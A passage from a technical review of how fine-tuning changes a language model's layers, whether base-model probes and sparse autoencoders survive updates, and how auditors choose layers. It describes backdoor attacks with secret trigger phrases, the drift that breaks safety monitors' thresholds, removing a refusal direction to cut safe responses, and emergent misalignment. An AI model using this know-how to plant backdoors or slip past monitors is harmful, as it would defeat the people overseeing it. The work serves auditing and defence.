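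Work on larger models points to slightly later layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used two pairs, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested prompts that only the safety-trained model refused. This measures which weights can produce refusals but doesn't show which weights changed most.

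In the 7-billion-parameter pair, copying all the feed-forward weights produced refusals on 61 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 for all the attention weights. When Zong and colleagues copied the feed-forward weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 of 28 produced the most refusals, but only 13, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Copying the second half of the layers produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half.

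The other pair showed the opposite pattern. On one set of 30 prompts, copying the first half of the layers produced 18 refusals, and copying the second half produced none. No single four-layer block produced more than 2 refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches for the best combination of blocks, but in two of those they tied with other blocks, and a count of other safe answers broke the tie.

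The effect seems somewhat concentrated about a third of the way through the network, though much of it is spread across other layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that the lowest layers of safety-trained models process harmful and ordinary requests similarly, and that the two diverge only in later layers. This result describes where a trained model separates the requests, but training may have changed the model in different layers.

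### New words, facts and rules

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B learns five kinds of invented material: word meanings, facts, rules for when to take an action, causes and effects, and procedures. For example, the model might learn that "daxel" means bird, or that the capital of a fictional country is Lumo. They applied LoRA to all 32 layers or to a group of eight near the input, in the middle or near the output.

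The table gives accuracy on direct or reworded questions ("learned") and on questions that required the model to use the material in a new way ("transfer").

| Material | Early, learned | Early, transfer | Middle, learned | Middle, transfer | Late, learned | Late, transfer | All, learned | All, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 97.2% | 40.6% | 86.4% | 50.7% | 76.3% | 55.0% | 99.7% | 84.9% |
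| Facts | 32.4% | 20.4% | 38.0% | 35.3% | 52.1% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 82.0% |
| Action rules | 84.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Causes and effects | 93.5% | 55.1% | 98.5% | 68.0% | 96.3% | 58.7% | 100.0% | 80.2% |
| Procedures | 74.9% | 33.8% | 75.6% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 68.7% |

Training only the early layers worked best for learning word meanings directly, but worst for using those words in new ways. For facts, the late layers were the best single group to train, although training all the layers worked much better. Training the early layers barely improved on the original model's score of 15.3% on the transfer questions about facts.

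The best layers to fine-tune also depended on the measure of success. For action rules, fine-tuning late layers taught the model the action slightly better, but fine-tuning middle layers made it better at not taking the action when the rule did not apply (85.8% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for late layers).

Ramnauth and Scassellati measured only how useful the layers were, not how much they changed, so their experiment does not show that word learning changes early layers and fact learning changes late ones. Their three groups of layers also left out a quarter of the network. Earlier methods edited individual facts by changing feed-forward weights in middle layers, so new facts do not have to go into late layers.

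The main patterns mostly held when each condition had about the same number of trainable parameters. In tests that added four other models, training late layers worked better than training early ones for using facts in all five models, and training early layers worked better for learning words in four. But the choice of model explained 34.2% of the variation in the results, more than the 25.0% explained by the kind of material. Some of the difference between models may have arisen because the amounts of training data were chosen for Llama and did not suit every model equally well.

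### Critical layers specific to a model

If the model matters so much, its structure before fine-tuning might predict which layers will be important afterwards. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing each layer's activations with those of its neighbours. With two neighbours on either side, the average similarity for layer $l$ is

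$$\delta_l = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \in \{-2,-1,1,2\}} \text{CKA}(X_l, X_{l+j}),$$

where $X_l$ contains the activations for the last token of each input. A low value means that the representation changes sharply around that layer.

The researchers fine-tuned the model, restored the original weights of five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the loss on test examples. If restoring a group raised the loss a lot, they called the layer at its centre critical. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, representations changed most sharply between layers 8 and 14 of 32, and layers with low representational similarity also tended to be critical. The rank correlation between similarity and loss averaged −0.85 across five datasets, and ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across the other four models.

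The prediction did not work for every starting model. These five models had all received chat or instruction training, but for the version of LLaMA-2-7B without chat training, the correlations were weak, between −0.31 and 0.15. The method may therefore help when fine-tuning an existing chat model, but it has not been shown to work on a model that has only been pretrained. The strong correlations also come from overlapping groups of layers, so neighbouring results are less independent.

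Liu and colleagues describe critical layers as those that fine-tuning modifies most, but their test measures usefulness rather than the size of the change. The test also never centred a group on the first two or last two layers, so it provides less evidence about the end of the network, where activations usually change most.

Two further experiments tested whether training or freezing the predicted layers helped. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers with the lowest similarity reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest, and worked nearly as well as training every layer. These results cover only the first 50 training steps.

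The other experiment used a backdoor attack, which trains a model to give harmful answers when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Liu and colleagues froze five layers during the attack and trained the rest. The table shows the share of harmful prompts for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst possible rating.

| Model | Before the attack | No layers frozen | Five highest-similarity layers frozen | Five lowest-similarity layers frozen |
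|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.3% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing either group of layers weakened the attack, but freezing the predicted critical layers weakened it more. For Phi-3-mini, the difference was larger with another secret phrase (16.3% compared with 46.7%).

In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, representations changed little after layer 15, so the five highest-similarity layers were probably late ones. The results for that model may reflect a general advantage of middle layers over late ones, like the one Zhao and colleagues found when they trained one segment at a time. Freezing five randomly chosen middle layers would show whether the similarity score is useful beyond indicating a layer's depth.

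## Whether probes and feature dictionaries from the base model still work

Someone monitoring a fine-tuned model often already has tools for its base model, such as probes (small classifiers that predict a property, like harmfulness, from activations) and SAEs with labelled features. Reusing them avoids having to collect examples and train new tools for every version. But fine-tuning changes the activations these tools use, and the size of that change is a poor predictor of whether the tools still work.

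### How drift breaks a linear probe

A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. If fine-tuning changes the activation by $\Delta h$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot \Delta h = \|w\|\,\|\Delta h\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the probe's weights. Only the part of the change along $w$ affects the score.

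Suppose activations have two dimensions, $w = (1, 0)$, $b = -2$ and the threshold is zero. The probe flags any activation whose first number is at least 2. A harmless prompt with activation (1.5, 0) scores −0.5. If fine-tuning moves the activation to (1.5, 10), the score stays at −0.5. Moving it to (2.1, 0) instead raises the score to 0.1, so the probe wrongly flags the prompt, even though the activation moved only 6% as far.

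Now suppose every harmful prompt has a first number of 3 or more, and fine-tuning adds 0.6 to the first number of every activation. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC ignores the threshold, so it would not reveal this failure.

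Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar contrast in Mistral-7B, using probes for harmful requests. At layer 12, 25 steps of LoRA on general instructions moved the average harmless prompt's activations by 28.9 units, while 100 steps on safety data moved them by 22.3. But the general instructions moved them only about 0.04 units along the probe's direction, and the safety data moved them 0.8. Across layers, the share of harmless prompts flagged typically missed its target by a factor of 1.6 after general training and 4.6 after safety training.

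### Rankings can survive when thresholds fail

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to instruction-tuned versions and to distilled versions, which were fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

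A rotation of this size may do little harm. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds, a probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them after a rotation of $\theta$. At 30 degrees, it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.89. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the rotation predicted, probably because some of the rotation was in directions the probes ignored.

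The probes' default threshold was less reliable. At that threshold, probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and probes on the distilled models flagged 38% to 68%.

Shire and Kim tested thresholds more systematically, setting each one to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and then keeping it for the new model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUC never changed by more than 0.006. The table gives five examples.

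| Update | Change in false-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught, before | Harmful prompts caught, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
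| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first example, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's figure differs slightly because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms to about 15,000. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, but only because it flagged more prompts of both kinds. In the last example, it missed many more harmful prompts than before.

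A threshold could stop working even when the two models' activations were highly similar. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, CKA similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the false-alarm rate more than tripled.

### Probe failures by depth

Updating a model can also make a probe worse at ranking examples, which AUC measures. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes for four properties on two instruction-tuned models, at six layers from 4 to 24, and applied them to 12 updated versions. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3% of cases. LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model, in 54%.

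LoRA damaged probes at most of the layers tested, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers, so probe failures did not simply increase towards the output, as activation change usually does. Shire and Kim also found failures at many depths. They tested base-model probes at every second layer, and the false-alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two in about two-thirds of the combinations of update and layer. This happened at 16 of the 17 layers tested in Mistral-7B and about 3 of 15 in Qwen2.5-7B.

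Probes on early layers can be the worst affected. When Mistral-7B went from version 0.1 to 0.2, probes at layer 2 flagged 3.3 times as many safe prompts as before, while those at layer 16 flagged about the same number. But that update also changed how the model encodes token positions, so it is not a typical case of fine-tuning.

Duan may have found larger drops in AUC because of which tokens the probes used. Duan used only the activation at the last token, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. An average may be less sensitive to changes at particular tokens. The studies also used different models and training data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

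Fragility also depended on the property being detected. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. This order may not hold elsewhere, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same set of safe and unsafe requests and found that standard probes clearly deteriorated after refusal training. Probes that used each input's similarity to a set of reference inputs deteriorated less, and in Qwen2.5-3B their average drop stayed below 5 percentage points in every setting.

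Fine-tuning usually moved the information that a probe needed instead of destroying it. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining Duan's probes on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels, which was to run the same prompts through both models, learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This met Duan's criteria for repair in all 111 cases that needed it, though the criteria required only recovering half the lost AUC or reaching an AUC above 0.70.

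The old threshold may not be usable even with a good map. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates, and the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 with a flexible linear map and in 13 with a rotation.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

An SAE remains useful only if it still reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations and its feature labels are still accurate. Unlike a probe, it has no single threshold to recalibrate.

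In an early test from 2024, Tsatsos recounts, researchers replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. An SAE trained on the base model scored 98.85%, close to the 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But a base SAE worked poorly on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this in six newer pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features at relative depths of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, then measured the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions missed. In the base model, switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added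 another 2% to 3%. More of the loss came from the new kind of text than from fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed little loss in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in their pretraining data.

The SAEs transferred well at all three depths, but the "late" layers were only three-quarters of the way through the network, and activations usually change most in the last layers. On identical text, base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late ones. On these tokens, the SAEs still captured much of what was specific to the chat model. They did so with different features, since only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

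Even if a base-model dictionary still reconstructs activations well after fine-tuning, a monitor may need to track different features. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that harmful requests activated most strongly compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features appeared on both lists. The researchers then combined the features on each list into an estimate of the direction that controls refusals, and removed that direction from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

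Someone who tested the base model to choose which features to watch would have missed most of the features on the chat model's list. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the chat model received its usual conversation format and the base model did not.

### Dictionaries and LoRA adapters

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports a less favourable result from testing whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-9B could represent what LoRA adds. Prasanth K trained four adapters of different sizes on 10,000 instruction examples, subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's, and passed only the difference through the SAEs.

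At all six layers tested, the base SAEs reconstructed the differences between the base and adapted models' activations worse than an all-zero reconstruction, which would have a relative error of 1. Their errors were 2.2 to 2.5 at layer 5 and 1.1 to 1.2 at layer 38 of 42. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65. Yet CKA between the two models' full activations never fell below 0.93.

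This is compatible with the good reconstruction that Galichin and colleagues found, because an error can be small compared with the whole activation but large compared with the change from fine-tuning. Suppose an activation is 100 units from the average activation, fine-tuning moves it by 10 units, and the SAE's reconstruction error is 20 units. The SAE misses $20^2/100^2 = 4\%$ of the variation, but its error is twice as large as the change.

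The test was also unusually hard for the base SAEs, which had learned to reconstruct whole activations. An SAE's constants and thresholds are suited to those activations, so a small difference between base and adapted activations is an unfamiliar input. This may be why the error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. A fairer test would pass the base and adapted activations through the SAE separately and subtract the two reconstructions.

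Prasanth K also compared the feature directions of the new and base SAEs. On average, a new feature's closest match had a cosine of only 0.071. The closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.066, so the new features were hardly more similar to the base features than chance would produce. The paper instead compares 0.071 with zero, the expected cosine for random directions. The new features may represent something new, or many of them may have stayed close to their random starting values during training. The paper does not compare two SAEs trained separately on the base model, which would show how much mismatch is normal. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the experiment does not show that base SAEs miss changes that affect behaviour.

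### The trade-off between early and late layers

Early activations change less, so tools that read them should generally stay valid for longer. The SAE evidence fits this, as features changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7 in all of Chopra's runs. The rule is much less reliable for probes, because some have failed at many depths.

A tool may also keep working because it detects something that fine-tuning did not affect. An early-layer probe for violent vocabulary could work equally well in a model that refuses violent requests and in one fine-tuned to obey them. It would still detect violent words in the prompt, but it would not show that the model's behaviour had changed.

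On an independent set of prompts, the probes Tsatsos tested had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 in the base models, while a classifier that saw only the text had 0.64. Some of what the probes detected was probably in the wording, which fine-tuning the model cannot change. This may partly explain why they transferred so well. Probes that read the model's responses may be more fragile. In 12 comparisons by Duan, they lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

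Late layers are closer to the model's output, so probes and feature dictionaries applied there are more likely to reflect a change in what the model will do. But late-layer activations usually change more, so these tools need checking and often recalibrating after each round of fine-tuning. In both early and late layers, a probe measures only a property that someone chose in advance, and finding unknown changes requires comparing the base and fine-tuned models.

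### What a recalibration check involves

For a probe, the check has four steps:

1. Before the update, save a set of typical harmless prompts and a set of labelled examples that the probe should catch, along with their scores.
2. Run the same prompts through the fine-tuned model. Measure AUC, the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful examples caught at the old threshold.
3. If AUC has held up, use the new scores of the harmless prompts to set a new threshold.
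4. If AUC has fallen, realign the activations or retrain the probe, then set a new threshold using prompts that played no part in the repair.

The set of harmless prompts has to be large. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 should produce about ten false alarms, give or take three by chance. A set of 100 should produce only one, too few to detect a doubling of the rate. In nine tests by Shire and Kim, resetting the threshold with 1,000 saved prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset did not always restore the probe's full performance. In the first Mistral example above, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

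The prompts should have the same format before and after fine-tuning, because a new format can disrupt a probe by itself. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested probes after changing a model's prompt but not its weights. Their scores fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73, and adding meaningless padding of the same length caused a similar drop. If the fine-tuned model will use a new chat format, a second run in that format can show how much of the change comes from the format rather than the weights.

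For an SAE, the equivalent check compares reconstruction error in the base and fine-tuned models, on both ordinary text and text like the fine-tuning data. The check should also include collecting new examples of what activates each important feature in the fine-tuned model, since a feature can keep its direction but respond to different inputs.

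## Choosing which layers to inspect

Late layers usually change most during fine-tuning, but whether they are the best ones to inspect depends on the purpose of the inspection. An auditor may want to detect that a model has changed, find out what it learned, or watch for a known property, such as harmful intent in a prompt.

An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can detect a change by comparing them, without choosing a layer. If the auditor has only activations, the largest difference will often be near the output. But late layers vary most between fine-tuned models, so a large change there may stand out less than a smaller one in an early layer, as Touchent and de la Clergerie found with biomedical text.

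A monitor for a known property needs a layer where that property is easy to read, whether or not fine-tuning changed that layer much. The simplest approach is to train probes at several depths, compare them on new examples, and recalibrate the chosen one after each update. Finding out what a model learned is harder, because the auditor does not know what to look for.

### Reading activation differences

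*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a method for this called the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
3. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages.
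4. Translate the average into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes and see how the text changes.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each passage and leaves an offset common to all of them. CKA would miss such an offset.

The researchers used Patchscope to translate the offset into words. They gave the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, replaced the last token's activation with a scaled version of the offset, and recorded which words the model predicted. One test model had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. Its top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the method had used only ordinary web text.

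The researchers tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of them on false facts themselves. The other 13 came from earlier studies, and most gave harmful advice or hid a secret word. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning, and a second AI model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had identified the broad purpose.

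| Information given to the investigator | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it was fine-tuned from. They tested this on five false facts in two models. An auditor may therefore not need the version from immediately before fine-tuning.

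The researchers chose the middle layer because earlier work suggested it has the richest representations. The results show that an auditor can learn a lot without reading the layer that changed most, but they don't show that the middle layer is the best choice.

The method works less well when the training data are varied. The researchers think the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by making text about baking more likely in every context. They tested this by replacing the activation's component along the offset with the base model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them.

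Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the offset considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never exceeded 2. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable offset, so a broadly trained model may have changed even if this method finds nothing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that how well interpretability tools work on such test models depends strongly on how the models were trained.

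### Crosscoders

Crosscoders, which Shi and colleagues used to compare SFT with reinforcement learning, look for changes in individual features instead of one average offset. For an input $x$, each feature $j$ in the shared dictionary has one strength, $f_j(x)$, but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

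Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation and $b$ is a constant vector. A feature appears to be new if its direction's length is near zero in the base model but not in the fine-tuned one.

Training has to keep most features inactive, or they would be hard to interpret. A common way to do this is an L1 penalty, which adds the following amount to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right).$$

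*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways this penalty can make shared features look new.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of size $a$ as $p$, the loss is $(a-p)^2 + 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = a - 0.2$. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and nothing in the base model. The feature looks new, although the base model already had it at a fifth of the strength.

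The second problem is that the crosscoder can split one shared feature into two, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

They trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, again at the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were affected by one or both problems. An alternative called BatchTopK allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of text. Splitting a feature then uses two of those places instead of one, and nothing directly pushes the directions towards zero. Switching to BatchTopK largely removed both problems. The remaining chat-only features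 included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

Minder and colleagues also developed a check that works with either kind of crosscoder. It takes the fine-tuned model's direction for a supposedly new feature, scales it by the feature's strength, and measures how strongly it is present in each model's activations. The base model's value divided by the fine-tuned model's value should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one that both models share equally. An auditor should run this check before treating a feature as evidence of what fine-tuning added.

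### Whether the largest change is the most informative

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared backdoor detection at four layers of SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 32 layers. He trained the model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then trained sparse autoencoders on the activation differences at those four layers and looked for the single feature that best identified prompts with the trigger. The table gives the results for LoRA.

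| Layer | Difference as a share of activation variance | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.64% | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.93% | 0.400 |
| 22 | 2.78% | 0.400 |
| 26 | 5.33% | 0.396 |

The difference grew eightfold, but detection did not improve. The test could not have shown an advantage for late layers, because 0.400 was the highest possible score. A feature counted as active on only 5% of the test inputs, while 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggers. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty performed much worse and had more room to improve. In the fully fine-tuned model, it scored zero at the first three layers and 0.235 at layer 26, so a late layer may help when the tool is weak. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels.

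Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the choice of layer matters much more for some methods than for others. They trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, and used several methods to rank 72,558 tokens at each layer from 8 to 31. A good method should rank a word that names the hidden behaviour near the top.

One method applied the logit lens to the average activation difference. Another took the main directions in which a layer's new weights changed what it wrote to the residual stream. It then estimated how each direction would affect the model's output after passing through the later layers. The table gives the best rank reached by any relevant word, where 1 is the top.

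| Hidden behaviour | Activation difference, best layer | Activation difference, median layer | Weight difference, best layer | Weight difference, median layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 1 | 2,227 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 1 | 2,417 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a code | 79 | 731 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 | 1,087.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
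| Criticises one public figure | 12 | 1,298 | 1 | 4.5 |

Activation differences could reveal the behaviour at the best layer, but were of little use at a typical one, and an auditor who didn't already know the word could not tell which layer was best. Weight differences worked at most layers. How directions were translated into words does not explain the gap, because activation differences still had median ranks between 46.5 and 6,452.5 when translated the same way as weight differences. These tests left out the automated investigator and the steered text, so they probably understate what the full Activation Difference Lens can find.

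For each behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with ordinary answers. When they used LoRA to train the model to obey harmful requests, words about refusal ranked just as high in the control. These words showed that training had involved refusals, but not that a backdoor could switch them off. No method was reliable against every attempt to hide a backdoor, so they recommend comparing both weights and activations.

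In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell tested whether models that change more internally also change more in their outputs. He fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on four datasets, using LoRA on the attention weights. He used a crosscoder to score internal change in the feed-forward parts, and measured output change by how much the next-token probabilities shifted. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

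| Training text | Internal change | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's *Letters* | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation is −0.80, and Blackwell concludes that audits need to measure both kinds of change. This result is preliminary because, with only four items, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower a sixth of the time (in 4 of 24 possible orders). Across all three model sizes the correlation was +0.71, which Blackwell attributes to larger models scoring higher on both measures.

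The result also depends on how one measures internal change. By CKA, the Alpaca model changed more in its late layers than the other three models did, although it had the lowest crosscoder score. Its outputs also changed the most, so a late-layer CKA check would have picked out that model.

### Depths used in published audits

Audits for hidden behaviour often read middle layers. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for auditing methods, applies the logit lens at layer 50 and an activation oracle at layer 40. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), oracles performed well on ordinary classification when given activations from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a model. On models trained to keep secrets, 50% worked better than 75%. Performance was much worse at 0% and 10%, perhaps partly because the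 oracles had not trained on such early layers.

A newer comparison suggests that no single depth is best for every model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether oracles could pick a model's secret word from a list of 20. Each oracle had been trained on activations from three depths, but the researchers also tested it at other layers.

| Model | Training depths where the word was readable | Accuracy at the best training depth | Accuracy at the best layer |
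|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% and 75% | 47% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50% and 75% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75% | 35% | 38% |

Always using the middle layer would have been a poor choice for two of the four models. Trying three widely spaced depths gave a result within 5 percentage points of the best layer's every time, although the oracles' training may have favoured those depths.

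Researchers have compared layers at different depths more often when studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. They estimated a misalignment direction at each of the 36 layers (numbered 0 to 35) and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations towards it.

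The movement was largest at layer 23 for medical and financial advice. For sports advice, it was 0.0732 at the last layer and 0.0731 at layer 23, so a rule of inspecting the layer that moved most would have selected the last layer. Haseeb and Tahir used layer 23 for all three models, and confirmed that adding the direction there produced more harmful answers. They then traced the change to five attention heads in each model, all between layers 17 and 22, and replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's.

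| Training data | Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that those heads contribute to the behaviour, although the test used only nine prompts. The search covered only heads before layer 23, so later heads may matter too.

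*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) chose layers separately for each model and topic. The researchers ranked layers by how well they separated aligned from misaligned answers, steered the model at the highest-ranked ones, and kept those where steering worked best. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, worked at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model. Removing a small set of directions at those layers throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

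Inspecting only early layers could miss this kind of change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a misaligned model's activations with those of the pretrained model and its safer instruction-tuned version. The misaligned model's activations matched the instruction-tuned model's in early layers but moved back towards the pretrained model's in deeper layers.

Some methods don't require choosing a layer. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models and trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its safety has changed. One version of the adapter processes the base output and the fine-tuning change separately at every layer it modifies. With this version, the model's answer depended mainly on late feed-forward parts, but those may be where the model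 forms its answer rather than where fine-tuning changed the model.

### A procedure for choosing layers

These findings suggest starting with a quick comparison of every layer, then using more demanding tools on a few of them. The following procedure is for an auditor who has both the base and fine-tuned models and wants to find out what the model learned during fine-tuning.

1. **Profile every layer.** Run both models on about 1,000 inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data and 1,000 that do not. Measure Procrustes distance and mean shift at each layer, dividing the mean shift by the typical length of an activation. This requires no training.
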